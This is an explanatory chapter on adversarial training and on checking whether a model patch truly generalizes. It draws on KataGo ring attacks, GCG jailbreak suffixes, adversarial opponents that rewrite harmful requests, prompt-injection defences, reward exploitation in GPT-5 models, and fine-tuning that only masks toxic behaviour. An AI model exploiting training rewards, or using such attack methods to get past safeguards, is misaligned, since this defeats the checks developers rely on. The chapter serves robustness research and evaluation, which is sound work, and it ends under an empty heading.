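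Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a second program to beat the Go program KataGo. This opponent played against a frozen copy of KataGo and learned only from its own moves. It could run KataGo's network to predict replies, but had no access to the network's weights. It first found a trick that made KataGo pass too early and lose. After the researchers blocked the trick with a hand-written rule, the opponent lost all 1,000 test games. They then ran the search again and found a more serious weakness.

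The new opponent lets KataGo build a large ring of stones around a small enemy group, then captures the whole ring. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture. The opponent won 97% of games against KataGo at 4,096 visits, and 72% of 50 games at 10 million visits, a setting that takes over an hour per move on a high-end home computer. Yet the opponent plays so badly that amateurs beat it. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned the method from the game records and, without a computer's help, won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot.

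In a discussion of *There are probably no superhuman Go AIs*, KataGo's creator, David Wu, proposed a cause for KataGo's misjudgement of ring-shaped groups. KataGo's network passes information from each point on the board to its neighbours, so it may count a group's liberties by adding them up from stone to stone. This gives the right total for a group that branches, but around a ring the running total can come back to where it started and count the same liberties again. Wu found that breaking the ring removed the misjudgement, even if the enemy group inside stayed surrounded. He estimated that large, vulnerable rings occur in fewer than 0.1% of ordinary games, so this way of counting almost never made KataGo lose a game in self-play.

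### Patched and beaten again

In December 2022, KataGo's developers set 0.08% of its self-play games to start from hand-written positions in which the ring attack was already under way. They later added ring positions that online players had found, which raised the share to a few tenths of a percent. These shares are far below the 1% to 10% that agents needed in the maze games, but KataGo plays a very large number of games. One version from before the patch had trained on 2.9 billion samples, and 0.08% of that would be more than 2 million.

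The patch took time to work. In *Kellin Pelrine Beats AI*, Wu, posting as lightvector, wrote that most of the early improvement was in positions a few moves before the capture, and that the learning would take longer to reach earlier positions. By May 2023, KataGo won all 50 test games against the original opponent with only 32 visits.

Wang and colleagues then trained the same opponent for another 1,155 GPU-days (one GPU-day is one graphics processor, here an Nvidia V100, running for a day). It won 47% of games against the patched KataGo at 4,096 visits, still by capturing rings, though it set them up slightly differently. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) repeated the experiment on later versions of KataGo in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* The last column of the table compares the compute used to train the opponent with the total compute used to train that version of KataGo.

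| KataGo version | Opponent's method | KataGo's visits | Opponent's win rate | Opponent's compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2022, unpatched | ring | 4,096 | 97% | 10% |
| May 2023 | ring, retrained | 4,096 | 47% | 13% |
| December 2023 | ring, retrained | 4,096 | 65% | 13% |
| December 2023 | same opponent | 65,536 | 27% | 13% |
| December 2023 | two-stone gift | 512 | 91% | 6% |
| May 2024 | ring, retrained | 4,096 | 75% | 9% |
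| May 2024 | same opponent | 65,536 | 56% | 9% |

Between the December and May versions, Wu added positions from both of the December opponents to the training data. The ring opponent's win rate at 4,096 visits fell from 65% to 3%, and the gift opponent lost all 200 of its games at the visits shown in the table. Tseng and colleagues then took the retrained opponent from 2023 and trained it for only 293 more GPU-days. It learned to make a bigger, more oblong ring and won 56% of games at 65,536 visits.

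The "gift" was a separate weakness. KataGo needlessly gives away two stones, as if it could then capture one back. The rules forbid that recapture because it would repeat an earlier position, so a group that KataGo had evaluated as dead survives. In a discussion of *Beyond the Board*, the researchers' summary of their work, Wu said that the same shape appears fairly often in normal games and is usually harmless. KataGo's raw predictions for these positions were the same whichever version of the repetition rule was in force. This looks like another misgeneralization, in which the network learned to treat the shape as safe even in the rare case where the rule matters. The ring patch probably didn't create it, because Wu found that older versions also misjudged such positions.

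### Nine rounds of attack and defence

KataGo's developers had added a small share of positions by hand. Tseng and colleagues wanted to see whether a larger share and repeated rounds would do better. They began with the unpatched KataGo and the original ring opponent. In each round, they trained KataGo against the latest opponent, then trained the opponent against the updated KataGo.

KataGo played 18% of its training games against a frozen copy of the opponent and the rest against itself. It trained only on its own moves, so games against the opponent supplied about 10% of its training data. In earlier trials, KataGo often became much weaker in general when that share was 20% or more, and it learned to beat the opponent more slowly when the share was 5% or less.

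Each new version quickly learned to win more than 95% of its games at 256 visits against the opponent it trained on. It also usually beat all the earlier opponents, probably because the training data still included games from every previous round. But the version that had been through all nine rounds was weaker than the unpatched KataGo, which won 66% of the games between them when both used 4,096 visits.

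The ninth opponent, which no version of KataGo had trained against, won 59% of games against this final version at 4,096 visits and 42% at 65,536. Tseng and colleagues also trained two new opponents. The first started from an early copy of the original opponent that had not yet learned the ring attack, and it never played any of the intermediate versions. It still found a ring attack and won 81% of games at 512 visits. The second started from the finished ring opponent and won 91%. At 4,096 visits, these two opponents won only 4% and 5%.

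To a human player, these attacks are nearly the same. They differ in the size of the ring, its place on the board and the shape of the group inside. Someone who can beat one could almost certainly beat the others, and in most of them the defender only has to capture the small inner group first. KataGo had learned to handle each kind of ring it met without learning to handle rings in general. After nine rounds, its fix was broader and held up better when KataGo searched longer, but it was still superficial.

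### Too few kinds of ring

Wu attributes this to the combinatorially large number of possible ring fights. The ring can have a big eye (an enclosed empty space), a small one or none. The group inside can be alive, dead or undecided, and the ring may or may not be racing to capture a group outside it. An opponent that finds one or two winning situations can keep using them, so it has no reason to explore the rest.

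One round of training against one opponent can produce many games but only one or two families of variants. Nine rounds supply perhaps a dozen families, which is few for a weakness with so many forms. Tseng and colleagues likewise identify the lack of diversity in training as one of two gaps. The other is that defences generalize too little from each attack. They suggest looking for ways to train opponents with less compute so that KataGo could face many more of them. The message sorter's developers could apply the same idea by running several opponents at once, starting some from scratch, and rewarding each for finding failures unlike those already collected.

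The researchers also tested whether the network's design caused the weakness, as Wu's account of the counting error suggested. They trained a new Go program using a vision transformer, which lets distant parts of the board exchange information directly. A retrained ring opponent beat it in 78% of games at 65,536 visits, so the neighbour-to-neighbour design can't be the whole cause. Tseng and colleagues think self-play is a likely cause, because a program that only plays copies of itself is unlikely to explore positions that neither side would choose. They don't rule out that a much deeper transformer would do better.

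### Which side pays more

Attacking took more compute than defending, if KataGo's original training is excluded. The nine rounds of defence took 282 GPU-days, while the nine rounds of attack took 5,114, about 18 times as much. The fresh opponent took 1,401 GPU-days, about five times as much as all the defensive training. Tseng and colleagues trained that opponent with less than 5% of the compute used for the version of KataGo it beat, but the total for that version includes 21,681 GPU-days of original training.

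The small percentage shows that someone with a modest budget can break a very expensive system. The GPU-days show that once developers have an example of an attack, training against it takes little compute, and most of the compute goes to finding the next attack. A company that budgets only for training on known failures will badly underestimate what repeated rounds require.

There is some evidence that patches made KataGo harder to attack. Wang and colleagues found that each gain in win rate took more compute against the patched network than against the original. They thought much more adversarial training could plausibly make exploiting KataGo take too much compute to be practical. *Beyond the Board* also reports that new attacks took more compute than attacks on the unpatched program.

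However, this depends on how much KataGo searches. At 256 visits, the fresh opponent won over 60% of games after 500 GPU-days, sooner than the original opponent had learned to beat the unpatched KataGo, so the nine rounds had not made KataGo harder to attack at that setting. At 4,096 visits, the fresh opponent stopped improving at a 4% win rate, whereas the original had reached 97%.

Even that plateau doesn't prove that KataGo was safe at high visits, since the ninth opponent was beating the same version at those visit counts. Training an opponent is also unpredictable. The original opponent made little progress for a few hundred GPU-days, then suddenly found a strategy that worked. If a search finds nothing within a fixed compute budget, a longer search or one from a different starting point might still succeed.

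More recent evidence from Go is thin. In August 2026 Ke Jie, who has won eight world titles, said on a live stream that people can now beat the best programs by "playing dumb", with messy moves that draw the program along until it collapses. According to 凤凰网's *围棋八冠王柯洁分享必赢AI方式* (2026), he said people could win this way even after giving the program nine extra stones. His description resembles the ring attack, but he didn't name a current version of any program, so it's unclear whether the latest KataGo still has the weakness.

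### Adversarial training in language models

The Go results come from one very strong program in one game. Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, ran a similar loop on language models of many sizes, from 7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters. The models did simple sorting tasks, such as deciding whether an email was spam. The main attack, GCG, added ten tokens of gibberish to the end of the text and kept changing them, using the model's gradients, until the model gave the wrong answer.

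In each round, the researchers attacked 200 examples, added them to a pool, and trained the model on 1,000 examples drawn from the pool and from ordinary data. Attacked examples made up 20% of the training data in the first round and 80% from the fourth round on. The researchers were more likely to draw recent attacks and attacks the model still got wrong.

On several tasks, the attack's success rate fell from above 90% to below 20% after five rounds, when the pool held only 1,000 attacked examples. With more rounds, it fell below 5% at every model size. Accuracy on ordinary text usually stayed the same or improved, so the high share of attacked examples did less damage here than in Go. But these tasks are much easier than Go, and the models already did well on most of them.

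Larger models needed fewer rounds of training, and therefore fewer examples, to become equally robust. They needed more compute overall, because each round uses more on a larger model. A larger model therefore suits a developer whose examples are expensive, for instance because a person has to check each one. If a program can generate and check examples cheaply, hardening a smaller model costs less. Without this training, larger models were sometimes less robust than smaller ones.

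Howe and colleagues also compared how much compute the attacker and defender need. At every model size they studied, when the defender doubled the compute used for adversarial training, the attacker needed more compute to keep succeeding 2% of the time, but less than twice as much. The attacker would therefore gain if both sides kept doubling their compute. Larger models started from a better position, and the researchers say defence could eventually win if that trend continues, though this extrapolates from models with at most 12 billion parameters.

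### How far the training transferred

Howe and colleagues tested the same models on attacks they hadn't been trained against. Training against GCG also protected models of every size against BEAST, a weaker attack that builds its string of text one token at a time. The training worked less well when the gibberish was placed elsewhere in the text. When it was inserted 90% of the way through, large models kept most of their protection, while small ones improved slowly or stopped improving. When it was at the beginning, no model was reliably protected.

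The models had evidently learned something about odd text near the end, and larger ones applied it a little more widely. None had learned to ignore gibberish wherever it appeared. The result for the beginning of the text is less certain than the others because the researchers could run it with only one seed. Position is easy to vary, and a patch that included strings in several places might have avoided the problem.

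*Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (2025) describes a loop in which the opponent is itself a language model that learns to write harmful requests in ways that get past the defender. The researchers then attacked the trained defender with other methods:

| Attack | Original model | After training with the opponent |
|---|---|---|
| The method's own trained opponent | 55.6% | 11.3% |
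| PAIR (readable requests) | 45.0% | 7.2% |
| TAP (readable requests) | 48.8% | 10.0% |
| GCG (gibberish) | 61.6% | 25.3% |

The protection carried over fully to PAIR and TAP, which write readable requests like the opponent's, but only partly to GCG. Self-RedTeam, another defence in the same comparison, was instead weaker against PAIR, which succeeded 37.2% of the time, than against GCG, which succeeded 23.4% of the time. A developer who tested with only one of these attacks could have judged either defence to be better, depending on the attack.

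### Measuring the cost of the next failure

A success rate depends on how hard the opponent tries, so some researchers measure how much effort it takes to find the next failure. In 2022 Redwood Research, a nonprofit that works on AI safety, measured that effort in minutes. It built a classifier to reject story continuations in which somebody gets hurt, paid people to write such continuations that the classifier would miss, and trained it on what they found. This training increased the time people took to find a failure from about 20 minutes to about 44, or from 13 to 26 when they had a tool that helped them rewrite the text.

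Doubling the effort needed to find a failure is a real improvement, but a determined person could still find one in under an hour. Those figures are for kinds of attack Redwood had trained against. A new kind might take less time, since Peng and colleagues' jailbreak filter did worse on altered strategies than on familiar ones.

*Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) counts the search steps needed for a successful prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that an AI agent reads. On a model with 4 billion parameters, successful attacks took a median of 19 steps against the new defence, compared with 11 against an earlier one. The success rate was also lower, at 2.9% instead of 12.5%. The median excludes failed attacks, so it understates how much harder it became to attack the model. It is also only a rough guide,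 because a "step" means something different for each attack.

For the message sorter, the matching figure would be the number of reworded hazard reports an opponent has to try before one wrongly reaches the routine queue. The developers could record it before the patch and after each round, with the same opponent and budget. If the number stops rising while the failures still come from the same variant family, money would probably be better spent on new kinds of examples than on more rounds with that opponent.

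Even a large amount of adversarial training data covers only the failures that the opponent can produce. Adversarial training can leave a hidden behaviour in place if that behaviour depends on a cue that never comes up in the search.

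## Testing whether the patch generalizes

Checking every possible input settled the matter for the counting networks, but few real models have so small a range of inputs. Other developers have to judge a patch from a limited number of tests. A sensible procedure, in order, is:

1. Before training, write the tests and settle the pass mark, the number of trials and the grading instructions.
2. After training, score each held-out family separately.
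3. Repeat the training with other random seeds and score those models too.
4. Search afresh for failures with a method that played no part in the patch.
5. Check ordinary and unrelated inputs for harm.

### Why the tests come first

Developers who already know how a patched model behaves will find it hard to choose tests fairly. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) at OpenAI forecast how often GPT-5.4 would misbehave in ChatGPT. To guard against this kind of bias, they report, they froze their predictions before looking at the real rates, although they had updated their method after the model's release. They had also registered three hypotheses, one of which was that their forecasts would be more accurate than assuming the previous model's rates would stay the same. The results didn't support that hypothesis, and without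 the registration they could easily have left the comparison out.

A test is also weaker evidence of a general fix when the patch data resemble the test. Suppose a message sorter with a general fix would pass a test on gas leaks 95% of the time, and one with a surface fix 10% of the time. If the two fixes seemed equally likely beforehand, a pass raises the probability of a general fix to about 90%, since 0.95 / (0.95 + 0.10) ≈ 0.90. But if the patch had included messages about gas leaks, a sorter with a surface fix would have learned the words in them and would also pass about 95% of the time, so a pass would leave the probability at 50%. This is why Claude Sonnet 4.5's near-zero blackmail rate was weak evidence of a general fix.

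If the model fails on a held-out family and developers add that family to the patch, they use it up in the same way. They then need a new family to test on, so it helps to keep a few in reserve.

### How many clean trials are enough

Suppose a model fails on a fraction p of inputs, and developers test it on n inputs that they draw independently. The chance of seeing no failures is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that would still give a clean test 5% of the time, set

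(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.

For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, which gives p ≈ 3/n. Any higher rate would produce a clean test less than 5% of the time, so the developers can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 3/n. This is the rule of three, which medical researchers use when a drug trial finds no cases of a side effect.

By this rule, 300 trials without a failure support a claim that the model fails less than 1% of the time, and a claim of less than 1 in 10,000 needs about 30,000. Published evaluations are often smaller than that. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz, 2026) cites one in which a version of OpenAI's o4-mini with anti-scheming training showed no misgrading in 2,800 runs. Even if the runs were independent, the true rate could be as high as about 0.1%.

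A single failure raises the upper limit on the failure rate from 3/n to about 4.7/n. An imperfect grader also raises the limit. If the grader catches only 80% of failures, 300 trials with no detected failures support a limit of 1.25% rather than 1%. For the same reason, *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for people who review medical trials, advises asking how thoroughly a trial looked for side effects before trusting a report that there were none.

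Testing several patches also makes it more likely that one passes by luck. A model that fails 1% of the time has about a 5% chance of completing 300 trials without a failure. If the developers make ten patches that all leave the failure rate at 1%, and test each on 300 new messages, the chance that at least one passes is about 40%. Requiring 530 trials without a failure from each patch would lower that chance to about 5%.

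### Paraphrases are not independent trials

The rule of three also assumes that each trial gives new information. Suppose the 300 test messages describe 15 incidents in 20 wordings each. If the sorter gets either all 20 wordings of an incident right or all 20 wrong, the developers have effectively run only 15 trials, and a clean result is compatible with a failure rate of 18%.

Usually the wording matters somewhat. Survey statisticians adjust for similar answers within a group by using

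effective number of trials = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ),

where m is the number of wordings per incident and ρ is the correlation between results for the same incident. With m = 20 and ρ = 0.5, the 300 messages are worth about 29 independent trials, and the limit is roughly 10%.

Paraphrases are still worth including. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) found that rewording a request without hostile intent could change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. A good test therefore has many separate incidents and a few wordings of each.

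### Held-out families, seeds and a fresh search

The sorter's developers held out four families of messages: gas leaks, appliances tipping over, messages in Polish and transcribed phone calls. Suppose the patched sorter forwards 99% of the hazard reports about gas leaks, 97% of those about appliances tipping over, 60% of those in Polish and 98% of those from phone calls. The fix works in three families and fails in Polish, but the average of 88.5% could also come from a fix that works moderately well in all four. If the developers weighted the average by how often each kind of message arrives, the Polish result might hardly affect it.

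Even a perfect score on all four would be limited evidence that a fifth would pass. If a fraction f of all the families they might have held out would fail, the chance that four random ones all pass is (1 − f)⁴, which is 5% when f is 53%. So even if four families pass, about half of all families could still fail, however many messages each one contains. If 20 families pass, that limit falls to 14%. Developers can test more families without writing more data by leaving out each training family in turn, training on the rest and testing on the missing one. This takes one training run per family, and it tests the training recipe rather than the released model.

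The pattern of errors also matters. If the sorter misses 8% of hazard reports that lack words like "smoke" and 0.5% of those that contain them, it is probably still using the old alarm-word rule, even if both figures meet the pass mark.

Training with other seeds shows whether the patch data produced the fix or the developers were lucky. One of the sorting-network repairs worked well with four seeds and badly with the fifth. Even if all five seeds pass, the true failure rate could plausibly be as high as 45%, so a few runs can reveal that a recipe is unreliable but can't prove that it's reliable. If the developers release the best of the five models, they should test it again on unused messages, because its score was probably partly luck.

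Next, an opponent that took no part in training searches for failures, because the model may have learned only its old opponent's habits. This happened with KataGo, which lost at Go to new opponents. If the search finds failures about as easily as it does in the unpatched model, the patch has changed little beyond its training examples.

### Estimating failures too rare to sample

Suppose a certain context, such as a hazard report inside a reply to an automated delivery notice, arises once in 10,000 messages, and the sorter fails on 2% of such messages. The overall rate from this context is

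0.0001 × 0.02 = 0.000002,

or 2 in a million. Supporting a limit that low with random messages would take about 1.5 million clean trials.

Importance sampling, the method behind importance weighting, reduces the work. The developers could write a test of 2,000 messages, half of them in the rare context. Each rare-context message gets a weight equal to the context's natural share of messages divided by its share of the test, which is 0.0001 / 0.5 = 0.0002. If the model fails on 20 of these messages and none of the others, the estimated failure rate is 20 × 0.0002 / 2,000, again 2 in a million. Allowing for chance in the 20 failures gives a range of about 1.2 to 3.1 in a million.

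That range is reliable only if the developers know how often the context arises. If they found it ten times in 100,000 logged messages, the true frequency could be anywhere from about half to nearly twice their estimate. Counting it in more logs takes fairly little work, because nobody has to grade the sorter's answers.

The main weakness is that contexts nobody thought of are not counted. Only testing on random messages can put an upper bound on how often those contexts cause failures, and 30,000 messages without a failure would still allow a rate of 1 in 10,000, which is 50 times the estimate for the known context. The developers should report both this upper bound and the estimate.

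### Recent methods for language models

*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) studied how to estimate the chance of an output too rare to find by random sampling. In small models, searching for inputs that trigger the output and then reweighting them worked better than extrapolating from the model's internal activity. However, *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) looked at rates between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion and found that, for the rarest outputs, the search often found no trigger and gave an estimate of zero, which shows only that the search failed.

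A model can also fail rarely on a single fixed request, because its answers vary between samples. Angell and colleagues gave Llama-3.1-8B 313 harmful requests. When they took only its most likely answer to each, 1.6% of the requests got a harmful answer. When they sampled 10,000 answers to each, 74% got at least one. They also estimated how often such failures occur by altering the model's internal activity to make harmful answers common, then correcting for the change with importance weights. The estimates matched those from direct sampling but needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples.

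The method that Reichherzer and colleagues developed is the closest to what a patch needs, because it compares a model before and after fine-tuning. Their main example is Qwen3-8B, which they fine-tuned to write code that compares secret tokens without leaking information through its running time. In 2,000 runs of each version, they typically saw no failures, so they couldn't tell whether the fine-tuning had helped. They therefore exaggerated the difference between the versions in reverse. For every possible next token, they set

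log p_α = log p_before + α × (log p_before − log p_after) + a constant.

Setting α to −1 gives the fine-tuned model, and setting it to 0 gives the original. Positive values move the model past the original, away from the fine-tuned version. At α = 4.5, 124 of 1,024 runs failed. The researchers used the token probabilities in those failures to work out how quickly the failure rate was changing with α, then extrapolated back to 0 and −1. In 37 of 41 tests of the method, the estimate was within a factor of three of the direct measurement. The method estimated rates of about 1 in 100,000 from around 1,000 labelled runs, while direct measurement could take hundreds of thousands.

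The method can be off by up to a factor of three, so it can't detect a patch that only halves a failure rate. It also needs both models' full next-token probabilities, and it can't find unknown failures because someone has to define the failure in advance.

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) forecast how the risk of bad answers changes as use grows. They estimated how likely each test query was to produce a bad answer, took the ten worst, and extended the trend among them to larger numbers of queries. When they used 900 queries to forecast the risk at 90,000, 86% of their misuse forecasts were accurate to within a factor of ten. They assumed that users would send the same kinds of queries as those in the test, which a determined attacker wouldn't do.

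Williams and colleagues instead took past ChatGPT conversations, removed everything after one of the user's messages, and had the new model write the next reply. This can expose failures in contexts that no developer imagined but some user has already encountered. The failure rates they predicted this way were generally within a factor of two to five of the rates after release. The worst prediction for GPT-5.4 was for "calculator hacking", a way of exploiting flaws in the training reward that had first appeared in GPT-5.1. They predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 and later measured 35.2. Most of the largest errors came from differences between the test environment and the real one, such as tools that behaved differently, rather than from changes in what users wrote.

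### How many kinds of failure remain unseen

Developers can estimate how often new kinds of failure will turn up without knowing what those kinds are. For example, a search might find 200 failures, 12 of which are the only one of their kind. The last failure found was of a new kind only if it was one of those 12. If the failures arrived in random order, each was equally likely to come last, so the chance that the last one was of a new kind was 12/200, or 6%. The chance for the next failure is about the same.

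This is the Good–Turing estimate, which Good published in 1953. Turing had developed the idea while working on the Enigma code, according to *Confidence Intervals Using Turing's Estimator* (2025). The 6% is a share of failures, so if the sorter fails on 1% of messages, about 0.06% of all messages will produce a new kind of failure.

*An Upper Bound on the Probability That a User Encounters an Undiscovered Defect* (Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas, 2026) recommends the estimate for deciding when to release software because, on average, it overstates the risk. But it isn't a 95% limit. When the paper simulated 50 reports of 20 equally common bugs, the estimate was at least as high as the true value only 57% of the time. For the 200 failures, chance variation in the 12 single cases alone gives a range of about 3% to 9%.

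The result also applies to users only if the failures come from real use. If an automated search found them, the 6% applies to what that search will find next. Duplicates have to stay in the count, because a list with one entry per bug would give an estimate of 100%.

The answer also depends on how finely the failures are sorted. *Blind-Spot Mass* (Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh, 2026) applied related reasoning to data from wearable sensors. Splitting 14 activities into 78 states by the sensor's tilt and the intensity of movement left more of the data in states with too few examples. The sorter's developers should settle their categories before counting, preferably treating two failures as the same kind if the same correction would fix both.

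Checking the estimate after every batch and stopping when it looks low creates another bias, because developers will tend to stop when the estimate is low by chance. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) derives a limit that remains valid however often developers check. The method works like a series of bets that new kinds of failure have become rarer than some threshold. The bets gain when a session brings nothing new, and a twentyfold gain is enough for 95% confidence. In recorded sessions with coding agents, the method needed an average of 3,045 sessions to show that fewer than 10% of future sessions would bring a new kind of failure. It ignores severity, so an unseen kind of failure that deletes a database counts the same as one that misnames a file.

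### Does each new kind cost far more to find?

Arbuzov, Mosbacker and colleagues (2026), in *The Architecture of Errors*, argue that it does. They assume that, within one application, the number of kinds found after T failures is at most A + σ ln T, where A and σ are constants. Finding q kinds then takes at least

T = e^((q − A)/σ)

failures. With their value of 1.85 for σ, five more kinds would take about 15 times as many failures and ten more would take about 220 times as many.

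They acknowledge that those multiples hold only if discovery runs close to the assumed limit. The 1.85 comes from a single point, 17 kinds in roughly 10,000 failures, rather than from a curve of how kinds accumulated, and they knew of no published curve for language models. They also consider Heaps' law, a power law for how new words appear as a text gets longer. With the exponents they read off the same kind of data (0.24 to 0.32), going from 17 kinds to 22 would take only two to three times as many failures.

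The coding-agent data show that much depends on how the failures are categorized. Li and colleagues used software to group the failures by similarity, which produced 538 kinds from at most 1,033 failed sessions. With σ at 1.85 and A at zero, the formula would allow about 13 kinds.

Developers can check the claim against their own failures. If kinds accumulate as σ ln T, the chance that the next failure is of a new kind is about σ/T. The Good–Turing argument then implies that the number of kinds seen exactly once should stay near σ, or about two, however many failures they collect. Finding 12 such kinds in a sample of 200 failures would suggest that new kinds are still arriving about six times as fast as the formula predicts. Finding each further kind takes more effort under both laws, but the 15-fold and 220-fold increases are too uncertain to justify ending the search.

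### Harm outside the patch

A patch can over-correct and make the model treat harmless inputs as failures. Suppose one message in 1,000 reports a hazard, and the patch raises the share of routine messages sent to the safety team from 0.1% to 1%. Overall accuracy drops by less than one percentage point. But for every 100,000 messages, the safety team gets about 1,000 false alarms and at most 100 real reports, and may start to skim everything it receives. Tests therefore need a random sample of ordinary messages as well as the harmless lookalikes in the held-out families.

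An efficient way to look for harm is to run the old and new models on the same 10,000 ordinary messages and have people read only the cases where the models' answers differ. Suppose the answers differ on 60 messages, and the new model is worse on 45 and better on 15. If the patch were equally likely to help or hurt, a split this uneven would occur less than one time in a thousand.

The changes may not be confined to inputs that resemble the patch. In *Local Edits, Global Spillover*, Awasthi, Gupta and colleagues explain why. Take a model whose score for an input x is θ·x, the sum of its features multiplied by the model's weights. To raise the score of one corrective example x₁ by r, gradient descent makes the smallest change to the weights that will do it. The score of any other input then changes by

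r × (x₁·x) / (x₁·x₁),

which is zero only if x₁·x is zero. Awasthi and colleagues prove a similar result for more complicated models trained on a few examples. If the weight changes that fit the patch also affect outputs elsewhere, the average change elsewhere can't fall below a certain amount. Keeping the weight changes small doesn't avoid this, because even the smallest change that fits the patch has the effect. In their experiments, the distance between inputs failed to predict how much an output would change.

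They tested only linear and simple non-linear models, and their guarantee weakens as the number of corrective examples grows. Spillover, as they define it, also includes changes that developers want, such as when training on chargers makes the sorter forward a message about a tingling toaster. The aim is therefore to find out which outputs changed and whether the changes are good.

Because distance is a poor guide, the checks should include behaviour that seems unrelated to the patch, such as how the sorter handles refund requests. Replaying old conversations is a good way to do this for a chatbot. Williams and colleagues showed that auditing such replays would have revealed calculator hacking before OpenAI released GPT-5.1.

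### What to conclude from each result

| Test result | Conclusion | Reason or next step |
|---|---|---|
| Passes new examples from the trained families; no held-out family tested | Undecided | Both kinds of fix would pass |
| Passes the trained families but fails most held-out ones | Surface fix | Add more varied families to the patch and hold out new ones |
| Passes some held-out families and fails others | Undecided | General only over the families it passed; find out what the failing ones share |
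| Catches the failures in held-out families but also flags their harmless lookalikes | Surface fix | The model has probably learned a new proxy; add contrast pairs |
| Passes a held-out family only after that family joined the patch | Undecided | Test on a family that is still unused |
| No failures in 300 trials, but they are paraphrases of 15 cases | Undecided | Write more separate cases |
| Passes with some seeds and fails with others | Undecided | The recipe is unreliable; retest the chosen model on unused cases |
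| A fresh search finds failures that fit the old proxy rule, with about as much effort as before the patch | Surface fix | Use the new failures to choose new families |
| A fresh search finds nothing, but the same search also found nothing before the patch | Undecided | The search is too weak to test the patch |
| Passes many held-out families and their lookalikes with every seed; a fresh search that beat the old model finds little; no harm elsewhere | General fix | Applies to the range tested; state the limit on the remaining failure rate |
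| The same, but unrelated behaviour got worse | General fix with a side effect | Repair the harm before release, then repeat every test |

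## Looking inside the model for a changed rule

A patched message sorter can pass every behavioural test its developers write and still contain the alarm-word rule. The rule could then cause errors on other messages or return after further training, so it helps to know what happened to it. There are three possibilities, and each predicts something different:

| The proxy rule | On new inputs | Under further training |
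|---|---|---|
| is gone | Any remaining errors don't follow it | It returns no faster than a model would learn it from nothing |
| remains, but a newer computation overrides it | Mostly right, with errors that follow the old rule where the override is too weak | Unrelated training can weaken the override, and training on the old behaviour restores it quickly |
| remains, and is off only in contexts like the patch data | Old errors appear in unfamiliar languages, formats or settings | It returns quickly, and some inputs bring it out without any training |

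Even after a general fix, the sorter should still recognize the word "smoke", because it needs the word to identify reports of real fires. But the word alone should have less effect on the sorter's output.

### Probes, swaps and relearning

To look for a feature inside the sorter, its developers could record the network's activity on 2,000 messages, half of them with an alarm word, and train a probe (a small classifier) to tell the two halves apart. If the probe also works on new messages, the network still contains information about whether a message has an alarm word.

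Activation patching, which is unrelated to patching a failure, tests whether the network uses the information a component carries. The developers run the sorter on "The smoke-grey kettle doesn't match my toaster", then on the same message with "slate-grey". They copy one component's activity from the second run into the first and check the score for the safety team. If the score drops, that component carried some of the effect of "smoke". Swapping random components gives a baseline for how much any disturbance moves the score.

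Haseeb and Tahir (2026), in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, used swaps on a 3-billion-parameter model that had become misaligned after fine-tuning on bad advice. They ranked 368 attention heads, the parts that move information between words, and replaced the output of the top five with the original model's. In the version trained on risky financial advice, misaligned answers fell from 50.7% to 12.5%. When they replaced random heads in the same layers instead, the rate was 55.3%. The final test used only nine prompts, with 16 answers to each.

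The relearning test measures how fast the old behaviour comes back. The developers train the patched sorter on a few messages labelled by the alarm-word rule and count the training steps until it follows that rule again. They need a comparison model that never followed the rule, because proxy rules are often easy to learn from scratch. They can also train the patched sorter on unrelated messages, such as refund requests, and check whether the old errors return.

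### The early evidence for a thin layer of change

In *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*, Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023) used probes, relearning tests and pruning (removing neurons instead of swapping their activity) to study small networks. In one experiment, they trained a network to count a given letter in artificial strings, and that letter was nearly always a. They then fine-tuned it to count b on strings that always had exactly one more b than a. The network could get every answer right by counting a and adding one, and it did badly on strings without that pattern.

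With a small learning rate (the size of each training step), the network kept its old ability to count a. Removing 5 to 15 neurons brought the counting back, and a probe could still read the count from the network's activity. Jain and colleagues called the added part a "wrapper". The computation did change in a related network trained with a larger learning rate on data without the b-equals-a-plus-one pattern, which supports including distinguishing cases in a patch.

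They also trained small language models to write stories, then fine-tuned them to leave out plot twists. One of these fine-tuned models wrote twists in 12% of its stories, the same rate as a model that had never trained on twists. After 30 steps of training to write twists, the fine-tuned model's rate was 56% and the other model's was 31%. After 3,000 steps the rates were 75% and 81%, so the hidden ability showed only in how quickly the fine-tuned model improved at first.

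*A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms* (Lee, Bai and colleagues, 2024) reports a similar finding in GPT-2 Medium. The researchers used direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected texts, to make the model less toxic. Its average toxicity score fell from 0.453 to 0.208, but the weights that promoted toxic words barely changed. Small shifts across many layers kept the model's activity away from the patterns that triggered those weights. When the researchers made seven of the triggers ten times stronger, the score went back up to 0.458.

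### What later work corrected

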